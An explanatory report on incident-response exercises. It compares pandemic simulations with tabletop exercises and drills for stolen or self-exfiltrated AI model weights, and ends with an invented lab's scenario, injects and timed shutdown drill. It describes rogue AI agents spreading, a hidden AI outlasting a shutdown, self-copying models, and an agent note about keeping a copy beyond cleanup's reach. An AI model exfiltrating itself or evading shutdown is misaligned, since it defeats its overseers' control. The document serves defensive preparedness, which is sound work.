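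Researchers have had more data on whether countries that looked well prepared did better against Covid-19. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks, ranked the US first and the UK second. South Korea came ninth but had far fewer deaths per capita than either. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections.

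Defenders of the index reply that it measures what a country is able to do, and can't predict whether its leaders will do it. That is true, but it also makes a high score less reassuring. Defenders also point out that countries with good laboratories count more of their Covid-19 deaths, and that rich countries have older populations, so well-prepared countries can look worse than they were. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality.

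Some of that team had helped to create the index, but their adjustments are reasonable and the result deserves weight. Preparedness probably did help on average. But a high score didn't guarantee that a particular country would do well, as the US had the highest score of all and one of the worst records among rich countries.

### Exercise Pegasus

The UK's next major pandemic exercise addressed several of the faults in Cygnus. The government described Exercise Pegasus as the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history, involving every government department, according to parliamentary records republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Department of Health and Social Care, *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, so participants couldn't simply follow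 the influenza plan.

Pegasus also started with the emergence of the disease, then moved on to attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage, over three main days in September and October 2025. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026.

The lessons have been slower to appear. Hallett recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and a plan of action within six. Live participation in the first three phases ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so on her timetable the report was due by early February 2026. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, the UK government draws on early findings but promises the full report only for winter 2026. It does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026, 13 months after those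 phases ended.

The government could argue that the exercise ended only with the recovery phase, which would move the deadline to about autumn 2026. The government also did better than in 2016 by using the early findings before the report was ready. But local services and care homes can't act on findings they haven't seen. After Cygnus, the local councils' association obtained the report only in 2020, through another organisation's legal action, and it didn't hear of Exercise Alice until 2022.

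Public pressure has at least increased. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a dashboard on those recommendations, last updated in November 2026. That same month, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) still called the country underprepared and criticised plans that treat emergencies one at a time. The competition between Brexit planning and pandemic planning suggests that this criticism has some merit.

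### What carries over to stolen weights

An AI lab can fail to act on its findings for the same reasons as a government. The engineers who would limit outgoing traffic from the weight stores are often the ones a product launch needs, and a launch has a date. An executive who hears that a working group is dealing with the findings should ask which repairs are finished and try one of them. (How to track repairs belongs with scoring the exercise.)

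A lab has less excuse for delay, however. HHS needed billions of dollars from Congress, but many of the faults that a model-weight exercise reveals, such as a wrong phone number or an unclear rule about who may cut a connection, cost almost nothing to fix. Those repairs should take days, so if any are unfinished by the next exercise, lack of money is unlikely to be the reason.

Like pandemic planners, AI labs risk rehearsing the wrong scenario. A lab that always rehearses an attack by an outside hacker may get very good at resetting passwords but never practise responding to theft by an insider or self-exfiltration by its own model.

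| What the pandemic exercises assumed | What participants didn't practise | A similar assumption about weights | What staff wouldn't practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is influenza | Testing and tracing on a huge scale | The intruder is an outsider | Responding when the suspect is a colleague, or the model that reads the logs |
| The outbreak is seven weeks old | Finding and containing the first cases | Someone has already confirmed the theft | Cutting a connection because of one odd signal |
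| Some drugs and vaccines will work | Deciding what to do without either | The logs are complete | Deciding what to assume when nobody can tell which files left |

No lab can rehearse every combination of facts, but it can use the last half hour of an exercise to change one fact at a time and ask which decisions would change. If nearly all of them would, that version deserves its own exercise.

The biggest difference between a pandemic and a theft of weights is the time available to respond. South Korea introduced a six-hour diagnostic test 11 days after its first case, and the UK built a national tracing system in the middle of the pandemic, badly and at great expense. Thieves can copy a one-terabyte checkpoint in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. Nobody will design a traffic limit or negotiate with a cloud provider in that time, so a lab needs the limit and the agreement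 in place beforehand. An exercise that skips the first two hours, as Cygnus and Crimson Contagion skipped the first weeks, would leave out the only period in which staff could stop the weights from being stolen.

Weight theft also differs from a pandemic in how secret it can be. Countries that Covid-19 reached later could watch what happened in Wuhan and northern Italy, and use the virus's published genetic sequence. The victim of a weight theft may be the only one who knows about it, so other labs get no warning unless the victim sends one. A thief who learns of the discovery can also move the files or switch to another way in, whereas announcing an outbreak doesn't make the virus harder to find. Pandemic exercises show every participant the same case numbers, so they are poor practice for deciding whom to tell and how much.

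A model that spreads by itself would be more like an outbreak. Responders would have to trace every machine that a copy had touched, warn the owners of similar machines and expect new copies after they thought they had finished. The lessons of pandemic exercises apply better here, including the advice to rehearse several waves and not stop at the first success. But in Palisade's experiments each new copy took an hour or less to make, so responders would have hours to do what health officials do over weeks.

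## Rehearsing the government's part: what AI crisis exercises have found

After a weight theft, officials may have to decide whether to warn other countries, order a data centre offline or treat the theft as a hostile act. Since 2025, several research institutes have put current and former officials through fictional AI emergencies to see how they handle such choices. Most are tabletop exercises that last from two hours to a day, and none of the best-documented ones centres on stolen weights. But participants got stuck on questions that a theft would also raise.

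### An attack with no known author

RAND began running its Robot Insurgency exercise in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs with a total of 50 participants. Each run lasts two hours and requires 10 to 16 people, who need no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

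In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Participants hear a briefing, discuss options that their fictional staff have prepared and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

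Participants favoured very different, incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. The right-hand column below applies the same reasoning to stolen weights, which the exercise didn't cover.

| Suspected attacker | What participants wanted | A similar response for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Hide how much investigators know, and protect the other labs |
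| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | Ask police and cloud providers in many countries to search |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | Describe the model to every country with the hardware to run it |
| Unknown | Protect critical infrastructure, isolate suspect data centres and prepare to disable dangerous robots | Protect the remaining checkpoints, ask cloud providers to search and warn likely victims |

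A government can't easily send China a detailed description of a missing model while hiding how much it knows about the theft. The steps in the last row are the most useful for a playbook because officials can take them before they know who was responsible.

Participants wanted the government to be able to identify an attacker quickly. The exercise revealed the attacker in its second turn, so nobody practised finding out who it was. In July 2026, an attacker's identity became clear when OpenAI and Hugging Face discussed stolen credentials. Government analysts might have been faster, but getting companies to compare evidence early could help as much and would cost far less.

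All four groups wanted to turn off the most dangerous machines without turning off everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could do it. They also wanted to attack the rogue agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of Smith's co-authors, examined the use of these weapons separately, and it looked like a poor option. The groups wanted experts who could quickly analyse a captured model, and noted that most people with those skills work at private companies. They also wanted a detailed plan written before the crisis, and said the US had not done the thinking needed to write one.

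Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate. Communications failures like those in Cyber Storm are easy to overlook in a tabletop exercise.

### Relying on the developer's word

RAND Europe developed a similar exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers over two turns. The first turn concerns FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals are using for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

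The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues recommend setting thresholds in advance. The officials argued about the pace and scale of the attacks, but a threshold based on attacks wouldn't work for stolen weights, because a thief may not use the model for weeks. A threshold for theft has to use facts a lab could establish on the first day, such as which model was taken and whether the thief has all of it. For example, a government could hold an emergency meeting within three hours whenever someone copies a complete model above a set level of hacking ability, even if nobody has been hurt.

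The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments need their own technical experts. The AI Security Institute helped develop the exercise and evaluates models for a government, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the July incident supports it, since the public still depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of its response.

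A government needs access to the model as well as experts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If a thief took a checkpoint that the lab had never shared, the institute would have no test results for it.

Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and purchasing as leverage to get more information from developers. That could work, but in the same exercise the government had backed FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A government that pays a lab has more to lose from exposing the lab's mistakes. Governments would do better to write a duty to share information into the contract at the start, when neither side has anything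 to hide.

In the second turn, a competing open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. The officials can no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer.

Of these exercises, this one comes closest to a leak, because an open-weight model, like a leaked one, is available without the usual controls and nobody can withdraw it. But a company publishes an open-weight model on purpose, whereas a lab that has lost its weights will probably want help and can tell officials what the files look like and what hardware is needed to run them. The exercise also skips the period when only the thief has a copy, so it is reasonable practice for the days after a torrent appears but not for a secret theft. In a secret theft, officials might still find the only stolen copy, and they would have to decide whether a public warning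 was worth alerting the thief.

Some of the measures the officials discussed would help even after a model is public. They proposed ways to protect vulnerable systems, including simulated attacks to find weak points. They also found that specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk was more useful than a general warning or silence. A government could draft those messages beforehand, because the advice to a hospital or a water company wouldn't depend much on how the model got out.

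### A shutdown that came too late

On 8 April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. The scenario centred on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. Participants played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They later saw signs of foreign interference and a hint that China might have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

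The ambiguous intelligence is realistic, since a spy agency could hear about trouble at a lab before the lab tells anyone. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the themes of the discussion but not the teams' decisions, so other organisers can't learn much from it. Its most specific finding is a remark by one attendee, Peter Huang, that "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such events. That is one person's opinion, but Gruetzemacher wrote a year later that very little work addressed what to do once an AI system operates outside human control. The institute has since done some of that work. In February 2026 Tkeshelashvili, who had been one of the simulation's two hosts, and colleagues published their warning levels, an early attempt at the thresholds that the European officials lacked.

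Another group of exercises uses AI 2027, a forecast in which developers build superhuman AI within a few years. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* was written by someone who played the rogue AI in one of them. About a dozen people took part, in roles that included the US president, a chief of staff and one person representing the entire field of AI safety. Unlike RAND's pre-written scenario, a person playing the AI can respond to what the officials do.

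In a different AI 2027 exercise, held in Washington with former officials and well-known AI thinkers, the AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, which took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and one participant later wrote that the players had lost.

The players never acted out that defeat, but when they reviewed their position at the end of the game, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The participant also thought they had hurt themselves by switching off every other AI that might have helped them fight back. Both judgments may be right, but they are opinions about what would have happened next.

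The advice to act early is sound anyway, because a shutdown doesn't reach copies that nobody has found. Whether an AI could hide on "a few computers" depends on its size. A one-terabyte model would need data-centre servers, which investigators could search for, but a model small enough for one chip would be much harder to find. The players' chances depended heavily on the model's size, and the organisers could have chosen a large or a small one.

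### Exercises since July 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a joint exercise between AI labs and officials since the Hugging Face attack. CISA's two exercises in 2024 remain the main public examples.

Governments and labs have continued to practise separately. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published the day after OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, describes a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to Chinese cyberattacks. The scenario involved a hostile state using AI rather than a lab losing control of a model.

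*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through the political consequences of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, whom they expect to move quickly to restrict AI. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Planning for Congress's reaction wouldn't help anyone find a stolen model, though the companies may also be rehearsing the technical response.

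The UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that officials were working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but it did not mention an exercise. It warned that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. The government is also considering how organisations should report near misses. These reports would give exercise designers real cases to use.

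Participants in both RAND exercises played members of a government, so the exercises couldn't test how a real lab would behave. In a joint exercise with a lab, officials could ask its staff what a missing checkpoint can do, time how long they take to answer, and learn whether the lab's lawyers let them answer at all.

### What the exercises are evidence of

RAND's Girven writes of the American exercises that "The goal is not prediction but preparedness", and regards the participants' discussions and hesitations as data on how people reason under deep uncertainty. An exercise can show that officials disagree about when to declare an emergency, but it can't show how an AI would behave, because the exercise's designers decide that.

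Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because the danger could be so large, although it is unclear how it might happen. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far, but RAND had written that spread into the scenario. RAND also wrote both turns in advance, so no decision in the first could have prevented the events of the second.

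A small change in an exercise's assumptions can reverse its result. Suppose one copy of a model escapes and hosts need 12 hours to find and shut down every copy. If the number of copies doubles every hour, there will be 4,096 by then. If it doubles every six hours, there will be four. The same decisions could make officials look incompetent in the first version and highly competent in the second.

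The same problem affects claims about how urgent the danger is. In spring 2025 CIGI, a Canadian research institute, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately, partly on the grounds that the most challenging scenarios are becoming more plausible. That may well be true, but a day of discussion isn't evidence for it. Technical tests, such as Palisade's experiments with self-copying models, and real incidents are better evidence.

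The findings about people have limits too. Of RAND's 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. In another run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and its own analysts decided which issues had mattered most. All four groups asked for a way to shut down robots partly because RAND had given them all a story about dangerous robots.

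More runs would help with some of this. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of another exercise in the series, about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency and may give some groups a tool that quickly identifies the attacker. If those groups reached a decision sooner than similar groups without it, that would be decent evidence that the tool helps officials decide, but not that their decision would stop the agents.

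The exercises are most convincing when they raise questions that none of the participants can answer. The need for quick technical analysis came up in both the American and European sessions, although the scenarios were different. RAND used much the same method in both, so the two results aren't fully independent. But the need doesn't depend on how powerful the fictional AI is, because officials would have to know what a stolen model can do even if it were only moderately dangerous.

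An unanswered question in an exercise shows only that the players didn't know the answer. RAND's participants had two hours, no preparation and no real staff to call, and an engineer at some agency may have had the list of vulnerable systems they wanted. A government can easily check whether the answer exists by sending each unanswered question to the responsible agency the next morning, with a deadline of a few hours. If the agency can't say who has the authority to disconnect a particular data centre, the exercise has found a real gap.

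## Building and running the exercise: a worked example

The lab and events in this example are invented, though several details come from the July 2026 incident. Wrenfield has 400 employees, sells access to a model called Plover 3 and is testing its successor, Plover 4, on the company's own coding work. Its exercise consists of a four-hour tabletop and two live drills.

Published guidance explains how to run an exercise but includes very little about stolen or self-exfiltrated model weights. CISA (2023) has a library of more than 100 situation manuals, each with a scenario, background and discussion questions, which organisers can use with minor editing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offers a free online tool called Exercise in a Box. According to Wired-Gov's *Exercise in a Box* (2025), its users include small and medium-sized companies, local government and the emergency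 services. IASME's *Test your incident response plan and build resilience* lists topics that are ordinary office threats, such as phishing, stolen phones and ransomware. A first-time facilitator could practise on one of the shorter exercises, but a lab has to write its own scenario about model weights.

### Objectives that end in a decision

The US government's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) recommends objectives that are specific, measurable and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional city must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill. An aim like "improve coordination between security and research" doesn't qualify, because nobody could say afterwards whether it had happened. Each of Wrenfield's objectives names someone who has to decide something:

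1. The on-call security engineer decides, within 15 minutes of an ambiguous alert, whether to cut the research cluster's outbound connection.
2. The incident commander decides, within 20 minutes of hearing about a possible running copy, what to ask of the cloud provider.
3. An executive decides, within 20 minutes, whether to halt training and miss a launch date.
4. The incident commander decides, within 72 hours of the alert, whether to go public while important facts are still unconfirmed.

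These objectives assume that Wrenfield already has a playbook and has given these people the authority to act. NCSC's *Effective steps to cyber exercise creation* warns against using an exercise to write a response plan and recommends workshops instead. This is good advice, because if nobody at Wrenfield has the authority to cut the connection, the tabletop will reveal that within minutes and there will be little left to test for the rest of the morning.

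### Who should be in the room

| Player | Whom to invite | What they bring |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whoever was on call last Saturday night | Authority to cut the connection |
| Incident commander | The next person on the commanders' rota | Authority over the whole response |
| Research | Someone who has worked on Plover 4's checkpoints | Knowledge of what the model can do |
| Infrastructure | The engineer who keeps the checkpoint inventory | Knowledge of where the files are |
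| Legal | The lawyer who approves urgent statements | Authority to release information |
| Communications | The person who answers the press at weekends | A draft that someone could publish |
| Executive | Someone who may halt training or take a product offline | Willingness to bear the cost |
| Cloud provider | A member of its security team | What the provider can see and do |
| Government | The official named in the playbook | What the government needs to hear first |

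CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) requires players with the authority to speak for their organisation. Choosing them from the on-call rota also matters, because organisers tend to invite their best people. The head of security would probably handle a suspicious upload well, but somebody else will receive the alert at 2:40 on a Saturday morning.

The cloud provider and the government may not want to spare anyone for four hours. They can join by telephone for the two or three decisions that involve them, under a short written agreement about their part. If they can't join at all, an organiser can play them. HSEEP calls the people who do this a simulation cell. An organiser playing the provider may respond faster and agree more readily than the real provider would, so the organiser should first make a test call to the real provider and use the response time from that call.

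CISA also says that planners shouldn't play, because they know what is coming. This is hard for a small lab, where the person best able to write a realistic scenario may also be the one who would respond to it. Wrenfield has its most experienced storage engineer check the scenario and invites a colleague to play instead.

Five people run the tabletop: a facilitator, someone who releases the injects, someone who plays outside parties who aren't attending, and two evaluators. CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) tells evaluators to write down who made each decision, what triggered it and how the person reached it, and not to prompt the players.

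### What happened in the scenario

Before writing any injects, the organisers need to decide what really happened in the scenario. HSEEP calls this the ground truth, the details that must stay the same throughout the exercise. Wrenfield's players don't see it until the end.

In this invented case, an intruder has stolen the key to build-07, an automated account. A staff member gave the account access to the weight store in the spring for a single job, and nobody revoked that access. Two weeks ago Wrenfield began using the same account for coding agents that run on Plover 4. Since then, the intruder has copied out 25 gigabytes of a compressed Plover 4 checkpoint on each of ten nights, and now has the whole 250-gigabyte file. A researcher made that checkpoint for an experiment and never added it to the inventory. A copy is now running on a rented server. At 2:10 on Saturday morning, the intruder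 starts copying the full-size checkpoint, which is one terabyte, at one gigabit per second.

The exercise includes a second checkpoint so that the first decision can matter without ending the exercise. If an engineer cuts the connection promptly, most of the full-size model never gets out, but the players still have an escaped copy to find. With only one checkpoint, a quick cut would leave nine people with nothing to do for three hours.

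Because the agents and the thief use the same account, the early evidence fits both theft and self-exfiltration.

Somebody should check the ground truth for consistency, since players look for clues in everything. France's cybersecurity agency wrote a detailed set of injects, *Situation Information file & guiding questions*, for an exercise at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The file lists an event at 4:30 p.m. on the sixth day before one at 12:30 a.m. on the same day. Players investigating a breach could spend ten minutes wondering whether someone had tampered with the records. Technical numbers need checking too. Wrenfield's storage engineer, for example, confirms that a transfer at one gigabit per second would move 225 gigabytes in half an hour.

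### The eight injects

Like the French file, Wrenfield gives each inject two times, one in the story and one in the room. Players arrive at 9:00 for a briefing. Play runs from 9:15 to 12:30, with a ten-minute break at 10:45, and a half-hour discussion follows. All time limits below are in real minutes.

| Room and scenario time | What players learn | What stays unknown | Decision due | Owner | Standard for passing |
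|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** 9:15; Saturday 02:40 | build-07 has sent 225 gigabytes out of the research cluster in 30 minutes. A coding test is using the account tonight | Which file is leaving, and whether the cause is a backup, an agent or a thief | Cut the connection, which also stalls a training run that costs $50,000 an hour? | On-call security engineer | Cuts it within 15 minutes without asking permission, then tells the commander |
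| **2.** 9:35; Saturday 03:30 | The file is the full Plover 4 checkpoint. An agent's notes mention keeping "a copy where cleanup can't reach it". The account's key was in use from an outside address at 01:50 | Whether an agent or a person gave the command | What to stop, given that the log-analysis tool also runs on Plover 4 | Incident commander | Within 15 minutes, revokes the key, suspends the agents without deleting them and moves log analysis to another developer's model |
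| **3.** 9:55; Saturday 09:00 | A compressed Plover 4 checkpoint is missing from the inventory. build-07 opened it on ten of the last 14 nights | Whether the whole file left, and whether there are other forgotten checkpoints | Treat it as lost? | Engineer who keeps the inventory | Within 15 minutes, reports it as lost, works out that four 80-gigabyte chips could run it and starts a search for others |
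| **4.** 10:20; Saturday 15:00 | A customer tells the support desk that an AI agent is attacking it from a rented server. None of the agent's messages are in Wrenfield's request logs | Whether the model is Plover 4, who started it and how many copies there are | What to ask the cloud provider to do | Incident commander | Within 20 minutes, calls the agreed contact and asks for the server to be disconnected and its disks and memory kept |
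| **5.** 10:55; Sunday 12:00 | The server holds the compressed checkpoint. Separate network records show that an outsider used the key two days before any agent had the account. The outsider also reached the server that issues keys for the training cluster | Who the thief is, and whether they can still get in | Halt training for four days to replace every key, and miss the announced launch? | Executive | Orders the halt within 20 minutes and names who may approve the restart |
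| **6.** 11:20; Sunday 20:00 | An anonymous user of a model-sharing site offers "Plover 4, full weights" | Whether the files are genuine | Treat this as a public leak? | Engineer who keeps the inventory | Within 15 minutes, asks for the file hashes and then the matrix shapes, finds that neither match and tells the lawyers |
| **7.** 11:40; Monday 08:30 | A journalist has seen the listing and asks whether Plover 4's weights are online. The story will run in an hour | What else the journalist knows | What to say | Communications lead, with legal approval | Within 15 minutes, has an approved answer that is true and doesn't suggest that all the weights are safe |
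| **8.** 12:05; Monday 21:00 | A second copy is running at a foreign hosting company, which isn't answering calls | How many more copies there are, and whether the thief will publish the files | Publish before the 72 hours are up, or record the reason for waiting? | Incident commander | Decides by 12:30, having called the government contact and privately warned likely victims |

The first 15 minutes of the exercise run in real time, so the engineer has as long to think as in a real incident. After that, the story jumps ahead by hours, and then by half a day or more. CISA's model agenda instead encourages players to decide without time pressure, and it gives 50 of its 170 minutes of discussion to business continuity and recovery. That suits a flood or a power cut, when a company has to keep operating through the disruption. A theft of weights doesn't stop the business from running, but the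 first decision is urgent.

Every inject also has one decision and one owner. The French injects came with broad questions, such as how AI companies and their clients could better share information about vulnerabilities. Those questions are reasonable for strangers from different organisations, but players can discuss them for ten minutes without committing to anything.

Players read the opening alert in this form:

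> EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE. COPPER KETTLE. Saturday 02:40. Severity: medium. Account build-07 has sent 225 GB from the research cluster to an outside address since 02:10. The transfer is continuing at 1 gigabit per second. A coding test is scheduled on this account from 01:00 to 06:00.

The scheduled test gives the engineer an easy reason to go back to bed, similar to the one OpenAI's on-call staff had on 27 June. The "medium" label is also based on a real problem. Hugging Face's alerts worked during the July attack, but they had the wrong severity, arrived over a weekend and never paged anyone on call. This account comes from SANS, a security training company, which drew on a debrief Hugging Face gave to security leaders after the attack.

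In the second inject, the agent's remark about keeping a copy turns out to be innocent, because the agent only wanted to save its test results from an automatic clean-up. Players are still likely to pick a culprit. Those who blame the agent may leave the stolen key working, and those who blame an intruder may leave the agents running. The commander passes by taking actions that are right whichever of the two is responsible.

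The organisers can also test whether information reaches the person who needs it, which was a problem for the leaders of OpenAI's response in early July. At the start, they give the researcher a private card that mentions the compressed checkpoint alongside several unimportant facts about recent experiments. If the researcher brings up the checkpoint early, the evaluators note the time and the players get their answer then. Otherwise, the third inject arrives at 9:55 as an email from a colleague.

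The customer's complaint in the fourth inject goes to the communications lead, who has to recognise that it matters and pass it on. This is realistic because OpenAI also first contacted Hugging Face as a customer.

The false lead and the journalist's call belong together. The listing is fake, so Wrenfield could truthfully answer the journalist's question with "no, as far as we know", but a flat denial would lead readers to believe that Plover 4 is safe when a thief has a copy. An acceptable answer would say that the files in the listing aren't Wrenfield's, that the company is investigating a security incident involving Plover 4, and that it will say more by Tuesday. This would confirm to the thief that Wrenfield has noticed the theft, but the thief probably knows already, because their server went offline on Saturday. In CoSAI's sample division of responsibilities, communications staff write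 such statements and lawyers are accountable for them, so the inject will also test whether a lawyer can approve a two-sentence statement within 15 minutes.

Wrenfield can reuse the first four injects in a later exercise with self-exfiltration as the answer. The network records in the fifth inject would show that nobody outside had used the key before the agent did, and that the agent's own commands started the transfer. The commander would have to stop all internal use of Plover 4 and search its past runs. Players who have heard about the first exercise will also find it harder to guess the answer if they know that either ending is possible.

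### What the facilitator decides

Players will ask for facts that aren't in the injects. A good rule is to answer only what Wrenfield could find out in the time available, and only after the player has said who would look and where. If an engineer asks which files build-07 opened, the facilitator asks which log would show that. If nobody knows whether the log exists, the facilitator says the answer isn't available and an evaluator notes the gap. *Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, suggests handling vague answers the same way. When someone offers to check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where to find it.

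Players should also look up anything they could look up in a real incident. If the commander wants to call the cloud provider, he or she has to find the number in the playbook open on the screen. Someone should then dial it if the provider has agreed to the call.

The same guide advises facilitators to steer away from technical detail. That works for its own scenarios, such as a chatbot that misleads customers, but not for this one, because much of the response depends on whether an automated account can open the weight store. The facilitator can allow two minutes for a technical question like this, then supply a provisional answer and assign someone to check it after the exercise.

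Wrong decisions should usually stand, because players learn more from a consequence than from a correction. The organisers work out the consequences beforehand:

- If the engineer doesn't cut the connection, the second inject reports that 600 gigabytes have gone. If nobody cuts it after that, the thief has the whole terabyte at 04:23, and the second copy in the last inject is the full-size model.
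- If the players rebuild a compromised server before copying its disks, the network records in the fifth inject are missing. The players then never learn whether they faced a theft or an escape. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, the rebuild had the side effect of clearing the agents' message board.
- If the executive takes Plover 3 offline for every customer, the rented server carries on attacking and a hospital telephones to ask when the service will be back.

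The facilitator should step in when a mistake would make it impossible to test a later objective. For example, if nobody calls the cloud provider, the players never learn what was on the server, and the executive has no decision to make. HSEEP recommends preparing extra injects for this, which organisers use only if an expected action doesn't happen. At Wrenfield, if nobody has called the provider after 20 minutes, the provider calls the commander. The commander has still missed the standard, but the exercise can continue.

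Some players will object that the scenario couldn't happen. NCSC says players shouldn't "fight the scenario", which is sensible, because an argument about realism can use up an hour. But an objection may also be useful. If an engineer insists that no automated account could read the weight store, someone can check that afternoon. Either the engineer is right and the organisers correct the scenario, or the lab has found a real vulnerability.

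The facilitator ends discussion of an inject once the owner has decided, even if other players want to keep talking. The whole exercise should stop if a real incident occurs, if players start blaming one another for actual past mistakes, or if somebody discovers a weakness that an intruder could be using at that moment. For example, if Wrenfield's real accounts turn out to have the same access as the imaginary one, the storage engineer should leave the exercise to deal with that.

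### The night-time page

One of SANS's readiness questions is whether anyone would be paged within the hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. SANS sells courses, so it benefits when companies feel unprepared, but this is easy to test. An hour would be too slow for Wrenfield, since 45 per cent of the checkpoint could leave in that time.

The organisers send an artificial alert through the real monitoring system at a random time between 1 and 5 a.m. on a weekend night. They tell staff that the drill will happen in the next four weeks, but only the exercise director and a backup engineer know which night. The evaluators record when the on-call engineer acknowledges the page, logs in and has the command to cut the connection ready on screen. The drill ends there, without anyone running the command. Wrenfield's invented standards for these three steps are five, 15 and 20 minutes. Hugging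 Face has set itself a similar target since July, so five minutes isn't unreasonable.

NCSC tells organisers to begin every exercise message with the word "exercise" three times and to let all staff know when an exercise starts and ends. Following this advice exactly would give away the surprise, but leaving the alert unmarked would be worse, because a half-asleep engineer might take the company offline or call the police. As a compromise, the marker appears as soon as the engineer acknowledges the page, along with a number to call for confirmation. The drill still tests whether the phone rings and wakes someone, and the engineer makes no real decisions on false information.

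During those four weeks, people may assume that any alert at night is the drill. Staff therefore need a rule to treat every alert as real until they see the marker. The backup engineer stays awake during the drill to handle real alerts. The organisers email everyone the next morning to say the drill is over, and the engineer gets the morning off.

Each drill pages one person on one night. Suppose Wrenfield's paging fails one night in five, perhaps because some engineers silence their phones. One drill would have a 20 per cent chance of catching the problem, and six would have about a 74 per cent chance. The drill is short enough for Wrenfield to run every other month, or six times a year.

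### The timed shutdown

Wrenfield holds the second drill on a weekday, first on a duplicate system and then on the real one. It combines a shutdown with the isolation of a decoy checkpoint:

1. The organisers start 64 copies of a small public model on Wrenfield's chips. The copies write meaningless text and have no network access. One restarts itself whenever it stops, and another runs under a different account.
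2. They put a one-terabyte file of random numbers in the weight store, with the same encryption and permissions as a real checkpoint. The backup system makes its usual second copy.
3. They begin sending the file to an outside server that Wrenfield owns, at a tenth of the normal speed limit.
4. The infrastructure engineer receives an order to stop the jobs, stop the transfer and make sure that nobody can open the file.
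5. Evaluators time three things separately: the end of the last job, the end of the transfer and the moment when a test account fails to open either copy of the file.

Wrenfield allows 10 minutes for the jobs, 10 for the transfer and 30 for the file. The self-restarting job and the backup test whether an engineer who types the right commands also checks that they worked.

The decoy has to be as large as real weights because some steps take longer with a large file. If Wrenfield isolates a checkpoint by re-encrypting it with a new key at one gigabyte per second, a one-terabyte checkpoint takes about 17 minutes. A one-gigabyte decoy would take one second and make the procedure look instant.

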